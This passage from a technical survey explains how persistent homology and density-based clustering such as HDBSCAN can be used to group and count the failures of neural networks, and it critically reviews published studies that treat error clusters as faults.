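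Most of the remaining columns need no reduction either. An edge and a triangle form an *apparent pair* if the edge is the last side of the triangle to enter and the triangle is the first to enter of those containing the edge, as with AC and ABC. Ripser can recognise apparent pairs directly from the distances. For 192 random points on a sphere, all but 53 of the 18,145 pairs in H1 were apparent, and those 53 were exactly the bars of positive length. Bauer proves that the non-apparent pairs in H1 are always exactly the bars of positive length if no two distances are equal.

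Ripser also recomputes matrix entries on demand instead of storing them. On the sphere data it took 0.66 seconds and 116 MB of memory, while four other programs took between 11.7 and 596 seconds. By default it stops at the *enclosing radius*, the threshold at which some point first has an edge to every other point, because beyond it the only bar of positive length is the infinite one. In the example this happens at 4.5, when B connects to F. A version called Ripser++, presented in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020), runs on graphics processors.

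A newer algorithm, presented in *RedZeD* (Kapulkin and Kershaw, 2026), was faster than Ripser in 21 of 22 tests. It keeps track of which edges still matter to the homology and skips triangles that contain none of them. For 400 points around a noisy circle, it processed only 296,911 of the 10,507,399 triangles that have no effect on H1. Computing H1 for 6,000 random points in ten dimensions took 1.12 seconds and 258 MiB of memory, while Ripser needed 86.5 seconds and 4,400 MiB. The gains are smaller in higher dimensions, and Ripser tends to use less memory there when the data has little topological structure.

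### When to approximate

A tester can often compute exact H0 and H1 barcodes for a few thousand failures. Approximation becomes useful for H2 or for much larger sets. Even then, the tester can often compute H0 on all the failures and approximate only the higher dimensions, because H0 requires only the sorted distances.

The simplest approximation is a random subsample, which works for studying large features but can easily miss rare failure modes. If 10 of 1,000 failures belong to a rare cluster, a random sample of 100 contains none of them about 35% of the time. Drawing several samples helps, but Graf, Pellizzoni and colleagues point out in *The Flood Complex* (2025) that a sample cannot reveal features smaller than the distance between its points.

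*Landmarks* are points chosen to cover the data. Farthest-point sampling starts with any failure and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. The largest distance from any failure to its nearest landmark is then at most twice the smallest achievable with the same number of landmarks. This method helps keep small, remote clusters represented, but it also selects outliers early. A *witness complex* has only landmarks as vertices but uses the remaining points to decide which landmarks to connect. Otter and colleagues note that it can recover the topology of curves and surfaces but may fail for shapes of three or more dimensions, so it is risky for embeddings of unknown shape.

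*Sparse filtrations* keep all the points at small thresholds and gradually drop redundant ones as the threshold grows. The number of simplices then grows linearly with the number of points, and the barcode stays within a chosen error. They suit large data sets that vary in only a few directions, because the constant of proportionality rises steeply with the data's intrinsic dimension. Graf and colleagues warn that very large sets may need such aggressive sparsification that the error guarantee no longer applies.

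*Alpha complexes* divide space into one cell per point, containing everything closer to that point than to any other, and connect only points whose cells touch. For points in general position in two or three dimensions, this gives a small complex with the same homology as the union of balls around the points. But the worst-case size for n points in d dimensions is roughly n to the power d/2, so 1,000 points in ten dimensions could produce on the order of 10¹⁵ simplices. Alpha complexes therefore suit failures described by two or three measurements, such as a vehicle's speed and its distance from an obstacle. A tester would have to reduce a typical embedding to two or three dimensions before using them, which can distort it. Their thresholds are radii, so two points 4 apart merge at 2, but some programs report the square of the radius.

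### Distances between diagrams

To compare two barcodes, an analyst can match the points of one persistence diagram with those of the other. Matching (b, d) with (b′, d′) costs the larger of |b − b′| and |d − d′|. A point may also have no partner, in which case it moves to the diagonal at a cost of half its persistence, (d − b)/2. The usual distances differ in how they combine the costs:

- The *bottleneck distance* is the largest single cost in the matching that makes this largest cost as small as possible.
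- The *p-Wasserstein distance* is (Σ cᵢᵖ)^(1/p), where the cᵢ are the costs in the matching that minimises the sum.

Suppose a second set of failures has the same square, but with E at (4, 0) and F at (4.8, 0). Its finite H0 bars die at 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 3. The optimal matching matches 0.5 with 0.8 and 4 with 3, giving differences of 0.3 and 1. The bottleneck distance is therefore 1, the 1-Wasserstein distance is 1.3 and the 2-Wasserstein distance is √1.09 ≈ 1.04. The H1 diagrams are identical. If the second set had no loop, the bottleneck distance in H1 would be only 0.207, half the length of the missing bar.

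The bottleneck distance measures only the largest mismatch between two barcodes, while Wasserstein distances also add up the smaller ones. If 1,000 short bars each shift by 0.01, the bottleneck distance is at most 0.01, but the 1-Wasserstein distance can reach 10. A developer who wants to know whether a large gap between clusters has changed may prefer the bottleneck distance. Wasserstein distances with a small p better detect changes in spacing throughout a set.

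The bottleneck distance can match an infinite bar only to another infinite bar. A complete Vietoris–Rips computation leaves exactly one infinite bar, in H0, so the distance between two complete diagrams is finite. If the analyst stops at a lower threshold, one set may still have three components and the other two, which makes the distance between their H0 diagrams infinite. The analyst can also use the bottleneck distance to judge landmarks. If every failure lies within δ of a landmark, then by the stability theorem the Vietoris–Rips diagrams of the landmarks and of the full set differ by at most 2δ.

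### Barcode summaries

Distances compare barcodes in pairs, but many statistical methods need numbers that can be averaged or given to a classifier. *On the stability of persistent entropy and new summary functions for TDA* (Atienza, Gonzalez Diaz and Soriano Trigueros, 2018) notes that diagrams have no unique average. Analysts therefore often reduce each barcode to a few statistics. The table gives four common ones for the example, leaving out the infinite bar. ℓᵢ is the length of bar i, and L is the sum of all the lengths.

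| Summary | Definition | H0 | H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bars | Count | 5 | 1 |
| Mean death | Average of d | 1.5 | 1.414 |
| Total persistence | L = Σ (d − b) | 7.5 | 0.414 |
| Persistent entropy | −Σ (ℓᵢ/L) ln(ℓᵢ/L) | 1.32 | 0 |

In H0, the number of finite bars is always one less than the number of distinct points, so counting bars is informative only if the count is limited to bars above some chosen length. Total persistence in H0 is the length of the minimum spanning tree, which usually grows with the number of failures. Mean death usually falls as the failures become denser, so neither total persistence nor mean death is comparable between sets of different sizes.

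*Persistent entropy* measures how evenly the total length is spread over the bars. The finite H0 bars have lengths 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 4, which are 0.067, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133 and 0.533 of the total. They contribute 0.181, 0.269, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.335 to the entropy, for a sum of about 1.32 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Atienza and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which would give 1.91 bits. *Separating Topological Noise from Features using Persistent Entropy* (2016) gives the range for n bars as 0 to ln n, so the maximum for these five bars is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats.

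*Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025) stresses that persistent entropy is not the entropy of the distribution of bar lengths. For example, five equally long bars have no variation in length, yet their persistent entropy is the highest possible for five bars. Persistent entropy also does not depend on the bars' birth values or on overall scale, so doubling every distance leaves it unchanged.

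A gap between clusters changes entropy a lot in a small set but only slightly in a large one. Moving E and F until the gap is 40 instead of 4 lowers the example's entropy from 1.32 to 0.39. A set of 1,000 failures has 999 finite H0 bars. If these are all the same length, making one ten times as long, as a clear gap between two clusters would, lowers the entropy only from 6.907 to 6.893. For a typical failure set, then, entropy mostly describes the spacing within clusters. Even for small sets, the published evidence is modest. Atienza and colleagues compared the H1 entropy of ten point clouds drawn from a normal distribution with that of ten drawn from a uniform one and found a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.046).

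Some summaries keep much more of the barcode. A *persistence landscape* replaces each bar with a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 at b to (d − b)/2 at the midpoint and falls back to 0 at d. The k-th landscape function λₖ(x) is the height of the k-th highest tent at x. In the example's H0 barcode at x = 0.4, the tents for the four bars of length 1 or 4 have height 0.4 and the tent for the shortest bar has height 0.1, so λ₁ to λ₄ equal 0.4 and λ₅ equals 0.1. At x = 2, only the longest bar's tent is above 0, and λ₁ = 2. *A Persistence Landscapes Toolbox for Topological Statistics* (Bubenik and Dłotko, 2015) provides software for averaging landscapes pointwise and measuring the distances between them. Infinite bars must be removed or cut off at a chosen value before the landscape is computed, and that value affects the result.

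*Persistence Images* (Adams, Chepushtanova and colleagues, 2015) introduced persistence images, which turn a diagram into a fixed grid of numbers. *Higher-Order Network Structure Inference* (2025) describes the usual construction, which places a small Gaussian hump at each point of the diagram, weights it by the bar's length, adds up the humps and records the total height at regularly spaced positions. The analyst chooses the grid, the width of the humps and the weights. With weights proportional to length, the bar of length 4 counts as much as eight bars of length 0.5. Vietoris–Rips H0 bars all start at 0, so their image is essentially a smoothed, weighted histogram of deaths, and the second dimension adds no information.

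### From a bar back to its inputs

Like the barcode, these summaries do not record which failures produced each bar. Even the landscape, which Bubenik and Dłotko describe as losing no information, keeps only what the barcode contains. To look at the images or prompts, the tester has to save more of the computation before summarising it.

For H0, the merging edges are enough to recover the groups. Deleting those longer than 1 from the example's spanning tree leaves AB, AD, BC and EF, which gives the groups {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}. The edge BE, which ends the long bar, joins the closest pair of failures from different groups. These two are useful to inspect because they lie on either side of the gap. The long bar records the gap between the groups and belongs to neither of them, because all the components are born at 0 and no rule based on age can decide which one dies in a merger.

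For H1, the link is a *representative cycle*, a set of edges that goes around the hole. The reduced ACD column is one such cycle, with edges AB, AD, BC and CD joining the inputs A, B, C and D. Not every program returns these cycles. Ripser works with cohomology and keeps only what the barcode requires, but Otter and colleagues list JavaPlex and Dionysus as able to return representatives. Kapulkin and Kershaw's program can return the simplices that create and destroy each feature, here CD and ACD. These do not include B, but the tester can find a loop by joining C to D through edges that entered before CD, which gives the path C–B–A–D.

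A representative cycle is one of many possible loops around the same hole. If the square had 50 failures along its sides, one cycle might pass through 20 of them and another through a different 20, and which cycle the program returned could depend on how it broke ties. The inputs on a cycle are therefore only some of the failures around the hole.

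## Counting failure clusters from connected components

Each finite H0 bar corresponds to one merger, so the sorted list of deaths gives the number of components at every threshold. If n distinct failures produce deaths d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ dₙ₋₁, any threshold between dᵢ and dᵢ₊₁ leaves n − i components. To report a number of clusters, the analyst has to choose a threshold.

### The gap rule

A common choice is to place the threshold in the widest gap between consecutive deaths. The six-point example has deaths at 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 4, so the gaps are 0.5, 0, 0 and 3. The widest gap follows the fourth death, when 6 − 4 = 2 clusters remain. Every threshold from 1 up to 4 produces the same two groups, {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}.

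A wide gap keeps small errors in the distances from changing the count. If each distance changes by at most δ, each entry in the sorted list of deaths also changes by at most δ. The gap of 3 can therefore shrink by at most 2δ, and the gap of 0.5 can grow by at most 2δ, so the rule still returns two clusters whenever δ is below 0.625.

The number of clusters can depend on whether the analyst looks for the largest difference or the largest ratio between successive death values. Suppose a network's night-time and daytime failures form two groups 3 units apart. Each group contains two tight subgroups 1 unit apart, and neighbours within a subgroup are 0.1 apart. Many components then die at 0.1, two at 1 and one at 3. The largest difference, from 1 to 3, gives two clusters, while the largest ratio, from 0.1 to 1, gives four. Both counts describe real structure, so it helps to look at the whole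 list of deaths before reporting one number.

The rule only considers gaps between finite deaths, so it always returns at least two clusters, even when the failures form one shapeless cloud. Some gap is always the widest, and in high dimensions it may be tiny even when the groups are well separated, because distances become so similar. The analyst therefore needs separate evidence that the gap is wider than chance would produce.

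### The merge tree and single linkage

*Single linkage* is a much older clustering method. It starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. A tree diagram called a *dendrogram* shows which clusters merged and at what distance. It is identical to the *merge tree* of H0, which shows how connected components merge as the threshold grows.

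The single-linkage clusters at a threshold ε are the connected components of the Vietoris–Rips complex at ε. Suppose single linkage stops once no two clusters have members within ε of each other. Each merger joined two clusters through a pair of points at most ε apart, so a chain of such pairs connects all the points in each cluster, and every cluster lies inside one component. A component cannot contain points from two clusters, because a path of edges would connect them and some edge on that path would join two different clusters. That edge is at most ε long, so single linkage would already have merged those clusters. Since the clusters and components are the same at every ε, the heights at which clusters merge are the H0 deaths.

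Kruskal's algorithm, described earlier for computing H0, therefore also computes single linkage. An appendix to *HOLE* builds its dendrograms this way and defines a new distance between two points as the smallest threshold at which they share a component. In the six-point example, A and C are 1.414 apart, but their new distance is 1 because a path through B connects them at that threshold. The distance between A and F falls from 5.5 to 4.

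Single linkage can produce every cluster count that persistent homology can. Athreya and Rosen, who developed *HOLE*, accept that the two are formally equivalent in H0 but argue that persistent homology adds value in how analysts use the tree. They point out that persistence attaches a measure of significance to every merger, that this measure is stable under small changes, and that an analyst can repeat the calculation with several distances. However, a dendrogram also contains every merger height, and single linkage accepts any distance. Persistent homology does add a precise stability bound, established ways to measure the difference between two barcodes, and a framework that extends to loops and voids. A developer who only wants groups of failures can use any single-linkage program.

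### Chaining

H0 shares a well-known weakness of single linkage. Suppose three more failures lie between the two groups in the example, at (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). The nine points now have one death at 0.5 and seven at 1, because each new point is 1 unit from the next. The gap of 3 is gone, and at threshold 1 all nine points form one component, an effect called *chaining*. The widest remaining gap is from 0.5 to 1, so the gap rule gives 9 − 1 = 8 clusters (the pair {E, F} and seven single points), which is even worse than reporting one cluster.

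One extra point can also change the count. If only (3, 0) is added, the deaths are 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The widest gap is then between 1 and 2, so the rule gives three clusters, one of which is the new point alone. The stability bound does not prevent this, because it covers small movements of existing points, and (3, 0) is 2 units from its nearest neighbours.

Failure sets are likely to contain points that bridge separate clusters. If a driving network fails in fog and at night, a few photographs taken on foggy evenings may connect two large clusters. Whether to count these as one cluster depends on the question being studied. The connecting images may show that failures change gradually from one kind to the other, or they may be a few odd cases that do little to explain either cause.

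### How HDBSCAN uses density

HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in several of the failure studies, reduces chaining by making sparse regions harder to cross. It first gives each point a a *core distance*, core(a), which is the distance from a to its k-th nearest neighbour. In the convention used here, a point does not count as its own neighbour. The algorithm then replaces every distance d(a, b) with the *mutual reachability distance*:

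max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

HDBSCAN adjusts the distances between points so that points in a dense region stay close together, while a point in a sparse region moves away from all others. It then runs single linkage on the adjusted distances, so its tree is the H0 merge tree of a Vietoris–Rips filtration built from those distances.

For example, two 10 × 10 square grids of failures might be joined by a straight row of nine failures, with a spacing of 1 throughout. With ordinary distances, all 208 finite H0 bars end at 1 and there is no gap. With k = 8, an interior point of a grid has a core distance of 1.41, since its eight nearest neighbours include the four diagonal ones. A corner has a core distance of 2.83. The middle point of the row has a core distance of 4, since its eight nearest neighbours are the four on each side. Each grid becomes a single component at 2.83 and includes the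 three nearest points of the row by 3.16, but the two grids join only at 4. The widest gap is now from 3.16 to 4, and a threshold in that gap leaves two large groups and three isolated points.

HDBSCAN can select clusters at different heights in the tree instead of cutting it at one height. It works down from the top and accepts a split only if both sides contain at least m points, the *minimum cluster size*. Smaller fragments drop out of the cluster. It then scores each cluster by summing 1/ε_out − 1/ε_in over its points, where ε_in is the distance at which the cluster separates from its parent and ε_out is the distance at which the point leaves it. An interior point of a grid in the example contributes 1/1.41 − 1/4 ≈ 0.46. HDBSCAN keeps a cluster if its score is higher than the total for the best clusters inside it, and otherwise keeps those smaller clusters. Points outside every chosen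 cluster count as noise.

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* describes HDBSCAN as choosing the clusters that persist longest without splitting. This is similar to reading long bars in a barcode, except that HDBSCAN's score measures persistence in 1/ε, which favours dense clusters, and counts every point, so a cluster's size matters as well as its isolation. HDBSCAN also cuts each branch separately, so it can find a tight cluster and a loose one in the same data, which a single threshold often cannot.

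By default, common HDBSCAN programs do not allow the whole data set to be one cluster, so they label a single undivided group of failures entirely as noise. This may be another reason, besides high dimensionality, why HDBSCAN left every sample from the radio network described earlier unclustered, as the activations may have had no split that the algorithm recognised. Running time can also be a problem with raw activations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), a run on one layer of such a network stopped after 341 hours without producing a result.

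### Minimum cluster size and rare failures

HDBSCAN cannot identify a failure mode as its own cluster if the sample contains fewer failures from that mode than the minimum cluster size, m. If m = 15, a mode that accounts for 10 of 1,000 failures can only appear as noise or as part of another cluster. A tester would need about 1,500 failures to expect 15 from a mode with a 1% share, and about 2,200 to be 95% sure of getting at least 15.

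The neighbour count k can also hide small clusters, though less obviously. In the original six-point example with k = 2, B is the second-nearest neighbour of both E and F, at distances of 4 and 4.5. The adjusted distance between E and F is therefore 4.5, although they are only 0.5 apart. E joins the square at 4 and F follows at 4.5, so the closest pair in the data never forms its own cluster. Many programs set k equal to m by default, so a high minimum cluster size both rules out small clusters and makes those barely large enough harder to separate from nearby points.

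Low values of m have the opposite problem. With m = 2, any two failures that happen to be close together can form a cluster, so the tester may have to look through dozens of pairs to find one rare cause. No value is a safe default, so it makes sense to run the algorithm with several values and inspect the small clusters that appear in more than one run.

### Cluster counts as fault counts

Since 2021, software testers have used HDBSCAN to estimate how many faults an image classifier has, using the method outlined earlier from *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. The researchers pooled each network's training and test errors to get better clusters. They represented each image with 514 features, 512 from VGG-16 and one each for the true and predicted class. They then reduced the number of dimensions with UMAP and clustered the images with HDBSCAN.

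| Images and network | Training errors | Test errors | Clusters | Errors per cluster | Silhouette | DBCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 85 | 109 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Digits (MNIST), LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 137 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), LeNet-4 | 5,636 | 1,157 | 141 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10), 12-layer network | 1,173 | 1,707 | 187 | 15 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
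| Objects (CIFAR-10), ResNet20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 177 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| House numbers (SVHN), LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 147 | 21 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The last two columns show how distinct the clusters are, both on a scale from −1 to 1. A point's *silhouette* is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A silhouette of 0.64 means that a is about 36% of b. *DBCV* (density-based clustering validation) compares the density inside clusters with the density between them, so it suits irregularly shaped clusters.

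These high scores are weak evidence of separate faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several settings for UMAP and HDBSCAN and kept the ones that scored best. UMAP can also break unclustered data into compact islands, as described earlier, which would raise both scores. The researchers drew heatmaps of the features in each cluster and found that most clusters had a consistent pattern. But HDBSCAN had grouped the images by those same features, so we would expect consistent patterns whatever caused the errors.

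The clusters may also mostly reflect which class was mistaken for which. Ten classes allow 90 combinations of a true class and a wrong prediction, and the LeNet-5 network for digits has 85 clusters. The study doesn't report how closely the clusters follow these combinations. If the match is close, the method mostly reproduces a confusion matrix. Encoding each class as one number also places class 3 closer to class 4 than to class 9, a difference that has no meaning for object classes.

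Retraining provides the best evidence that the clusters are related to the causes of failure. Besides ResNet20, whose results appear earlier, the researchers tested the 12-layer network, using five random splits of each cluster. After retraining on 85% of a cluster, this network correctly classified an average of 66.6% of the held-out images from that cluster, compared with 27.7% of the images from other clusters. Across the ten clusters, accuracy on the held-out images ranged from 55% to 80%, while accuracy on images from other clusters hardly varied.

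The experiment did not include a control run that retrained the network without added images. The network got every image in the clusters wrong before retraining, but some were probably near misses that a new training run would get right anyway. Part of the 27.7% may therefore be unrelated to shared causes. The test also covered only the ten largest clusters of each network. An average cluster of the 12-layer network has about 15 images, which would leave two for testing.

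Clusters of errors might merely mirror clusters in the data as a whole. To check this, the researchers clustered the entire test set in the same way and drew 60 random subsets at each of four sizes. For every subset, they counted the data clusters and error clusters represented in it. The two counts had no significant positive correlation in any of the eight comparisons across two networks. This suggests that error clusters are not just a copy of the data clusters, although matching the clusters directly would have been more convincing than comparing totals.

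The networks had low accuracy. LeNet-5 reached 87.85% on handwritten digits, while the same design can reach about 99% with ordinary training. Most of its 9,270 errors would probably disappear with better training, so we may learn little from its 85 clusters about the errors of a well-trained network.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Two later studies tested the link between clusters and faults again. *GIST* (2023) applied a modified version of the method to artificially generated test inputs. Retraining again helped more inside a cluster than outside it, but the separation was imperfect, and the study suggests that many inputs have several types of fault at once. The difference in benefit was largest for inputs made by slightly perturbing original images, so shared seed images may explain some of it.

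*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) comes closest to a replication, repeating both the heatmaps and the 85% retraining test on other datasets. It picks three random clusters from the best-scoring pipeline for one of the models. On every dataset, the retrained model was significantly more accurate on the cluster it was retrained on than on others. The study concludes that each cluster represents a unique fault, but the experiment can't show this. If the algorithm had split one fault into two clusters of slightly different images, retraining on one would probably still improve accuracy more on that cluster than on the other.

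Other work uses the cluster counts without repeating the retraining test. *TEASMA* (2023), a method for judging whether a test set is adequate, assumes that all inputs in a cluster fail because of one fault, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues estimate faults in the same way. Both check the clusters by inspection and with the two quality scores. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) ranks ten methods for choosing test images by how many error clusters each one reaches. Its own method beats the next best by at most 4 percentage points, so a different clustering of the same errors could change the ranking.

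### How many clusters each cause produces

In all of these studies, the true number of faults is unknown. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), Attaoui and colleagues avoided this problem by creating failures with known causes. They took images that a network handled correctly and altered them until it failed, using changes such as blur, noise, darkness, a hand in front of the face and an unfamiliar object on a car seat. They did this for six networks with automotive uses, such as detecting where a driver is looking, which gave 29 combinations of a network and an injected cause. Each network's set also included ordinary failures.

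The researchers compared 99 pipelines, each combining a source of features, an optional reduction step and a clustering algorithm. Many used *DBSCAN*, the predecessor of HDBSCAN, which works at a single threshold ε. A point with enough neighbours within ε is a core point, core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, and a point with no core point within ε is noise. DBSCAN thus counts the components formed by dense points at one scale of a filtration. To set ε, the researchers sorted every point's distance to its nearest neighbour and looked for the bend where the curve starts to rise steeply. When no two distances are equal, these nearest-neighbour distances are also H0 deaths, so this method is related to the gap rule.

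The *purity* of a cluster was the share of its images that had its most common injected cause. A pipeline covered a cause if that cause accounted for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster. A separate experiment varied how common each cause was, and a cause counted as rare if it accounted for less than 18% of the failures.

| Features, reduction and clustering | Mean purity | Causes covered (of 29) | Clusters | Clusters per covered cause | Rare causes covered |
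|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 174 | 6.2 | 85% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 179 | 6.6 | 71% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 161 | 5.6 | 82% |
| ResNet-50, no reduction, HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 24 | 284 | 11.8 | 66% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 91.0% | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 46% |

K-means, in the last row, divides the data into a chosen number of compact groups around central points. The researchers recommend the first pipeline, mainly because it did best on rare causes, although no pipeline did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures. The first pipeline was also among the best on three networks' ordinary failures, covering all the known scenarios with clusters that were 87% pure on average. The HDBSCAN pipeline also skipped UMAP, so its low figure does not show that HDBSCAN is worse than DBSCAN.

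The number of clusters per cause is the most important result for counting faults. The recommended pipeline produced about six clusters for every cause it found. For the network that classifies head poses, it produced 77 clusters for eight injected causes. Eight causes and nine poses make 72 combinations, so the pipeline may have split the same cause by pose. The study does not report whether the clusters match these combinations.

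K-means produced 24 clusters, the closest to the true total of 29 causes, but it missed nine of those causes. A method can therefore get the number of clusters roughly right without identifying the correct clusters.

The two main measures also do not penalise splitting. A pipeline that put every image in its own cluster would have perfect purity and cover every cause. Attaoui and colleagues think the extra clusters add little work, since an engineer can look through the images of a pure cluster quickly, and the recommended pipeline still left 91% fewer items to inspect than going through the images one at a time. That view is reasonable if the aim is to find causes, but it does not justify treating 187 clusters as 187 faults. A ratio of six from different networks and a different algorithm cannot be used to correct that figure, but it shows how large the error might be.

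Some evidence suggests that clusters also relate to faults inside a network. In *TopoMap* (2025), inputs that exposed an injected fault were concentrated in a few clusters, often only one.

### Counting components directly with *HOLE*

*HOLE*, released in December 2025, identifies clusters directly from H0. Athreya and Rosen leave out loops and voids because they study how well a network separates its classes. Their main example is a vision transformer that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96% accuracy. They record its activations on 200 test images, 20 from each class, and compute cosine distances between these activations at every layer.

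At 96% accuracy, only about eight of the 200 points come from misclassified images. *HOLE* therefore provides evidence about how H0 behaves on real activations, but does not show whether failures form clusters.

To decide which scale to display, *HOLE* compares the components with the true classes. Let Cₖ be the components, Tⱼ the classes and N the number of images:

- Purity is (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |Cₖ ∩ Tⱼ|, the fraction of images that belong to the largest class in their component. It falls when components mix classes.
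- Homogeneity is (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ |Tⱼ ∩ Cₖ|, the fraction of images that lie in the component holding most of their class. It falls when a class is spread over several components.

As the threshold grows, purity never rises and homogeneity never falls. *HOLE* uses the threshold that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. The table gives averages over three samples of 200 images, with layers numbered from 0.

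| Layer | Components | Homogeneity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 180 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Homogeneity rises sharply in the last two layers, where most images of a class come together in one component. The count of 199 in the first layer, however, reflects the scoring formula more than the network. The score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715 if every image is its own component, but only 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37 if all the images are in one component. The formula therefore favours almost complete fragmentation in a layer with no class structure. With the two weights swapped, it would favour a single component for the same barcode.

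Even in the last layer, the method finds 33 components for ten classes. Removing very small components brings the count close to ten. In ten samples of 200 images, the number of components at the first displayed threshold ranged from 18 to 52 without this filter and was always 9 or 10 with it.

The unfiltered count also depends heavily on the number of images. With the same network and ten classes, the last layer had 23 components for 250 images, 138 for 500, 260 for 1,000 and 464 for 2,000. A tester who doubled the size of a failure set might see a similar jump without finding any new kind of failure.

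Noise raises the count as well. Athreya and Rosen repeated the analysis on corrupted versions of the images:

| Corruption | Accuracy | Components | Purity | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Fog, medium | 92.2% | 34 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Motion blur, strongest | 81.8% | 94 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

The corruptions break each class into small pieces without pushing different classes together, since purity barely changes. The strongest noise produces 128 components on its own. If failures behave the same way, a cause that degrades images badly may produce many small clusters, while a mild one leaves a few large ones.

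Uneven samples also make the count less reliable. In tests with different numbers of images per class, an average of 91% to 93% of a class stayed in one component if the class had at least 15 images. For classes with five or fewer, the average fell to between 77% and 82%, and the filter for small components could remove such a class from the display. The filter corrects the total, but it may also delete the rare failures that a safety team most needs to find.

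A tester with unexplained errors could not choose the scale as *HOLE* does, because the formula requires each image's group label. For unlabelled data, Athreya and Rosen suggest a rule such as the largest persistence gap, but they do not test it. A tester could also inject failures with known causes, use those causes as labels to choose a threshold, and apply that threshold to the unexplained errors. This would work only if both sets had similar spacing, and the results on noise and sample size suggest that their spacing would often differ.

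## Interpreting loops and voids among failures

The clustering methods described so far, including *HOLE*, use only H0. A long bar in H1 would mean that failures surround an empty part of the embedding, which could have several explanations.

| Explanation | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic factor | The failures vary in something that repeats, such as rotation angle or time of day | Check whether the factor goes through a full cycle along the loop |
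| Sampling gap | The network also fails in the empty part, but the tester has no failures from there | Find new inputs in the gap and check that the network fails on them |
| Pocket of success | The network works in the empty part | Find new inputs in the gap and check that the network handles them correctly |

No published study appears to compute a barcode on a failure set, so the examples below are either constructed or come from other kinds of data.

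### Failures at different rotation angles

Suppose a tester rotates a photograph in steps of 10°, and the embeddings of the 36 versions lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. If the network fails at every angle, the failures form a ring. Neighbours are 2 sin 5° ≈ 0.17 apart, so the loop appears at 0.17. It fills in at √3 ≈ 1.73, the side length of the smallest triangle with corners on the circle that covers the centre. If the network fails at only some angles, the failures form an arc.

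| Angles at which the network fails | Gap between the ends | H1 bar |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.17 to 1.73 |
| 30° to 330° | 60° | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| 60° to 300° | 120° | None |
| 60° to 120° | 300° | None |

With a gap of 120°, a triangle covers the centre as soon as the ends of the arc join, so there is no bar. With a gap of 300°, the ends of the arc are the two failures farthest apart, so every other pair has already joined by the time they do, and no hole can form. A gap narrower than 120° only delays the loop, so a network that works near the upright position and fails everywhere else still produces one, but with a much later birth.

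Real failures can be concentrated at a few angles. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the orientation of 300 photographs, each shown at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right for 99% of upright images and 93% of upside-down ones, but only 69% at 90° and 19% at 270°. About 93% of its errors came from the two opposite orientations, 90° and 270°. On the circle in the example, these errors would form two clusters and no loop.

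With many photographs, differences in content can blur the ring. A tester can remove much of this effect by rotating each photograph through all the angles and subtracting its average embedding from the embedding at each angle. The choice of layer also matters. Datta and colleagues expect a well-trained network to turn each class into a single component without loops, so a ring in an early layer may be gone by the last one.

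### Finding out what a loop represents

The simplest way to test whether a known factor explains a loop is to colour the inputs on a representative cycle by that factor. For a cyclic factor, the tester adds up the changes from each input to the next and back to the first, taking the shorter way round each time. If the rotation angles along the cycle are 10°, 80°, 150°, 220° and 290°, the changes add up to 360°, one full turn, so rotation may explain the loop. If another cycle consists of photographs taken at 9:00, 10:00, 11:00 and 10:00, the changes add up to zero, so time of day does not explain that loop.

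Failures can form a loop in brightness and blur even though neither property is cyclic. If brightness rises and falls once around the loop and blur does the same a quarter of a cycle later, the failures surround a region of moderate brightness and moderate blur. Either the sampling missed that region or the network succeeds there.

The colouring can depend on which cycle the program returns. If two holes exist at the same threshold, the cycle for one bar may also go around the other hole. *Topological Optimal Transport for Geometric Cycle Matching* (2024) warns that the choice of cycles can bias later analysis. Finding the best cycles is computationally hard in general, but *Persistent Cycle Representatives and Generalized Landscapes for Codimension 1 Persistent Homology* (Lenzen and Renkin, 2025) lists loops among the cases with efficient algorithms. *Minimal Cycle Representatives in Persistent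 Homology using Linear Programming* (2021) points out that choosing the shortest cycle for each hole separately may still not give the shortest set overall.

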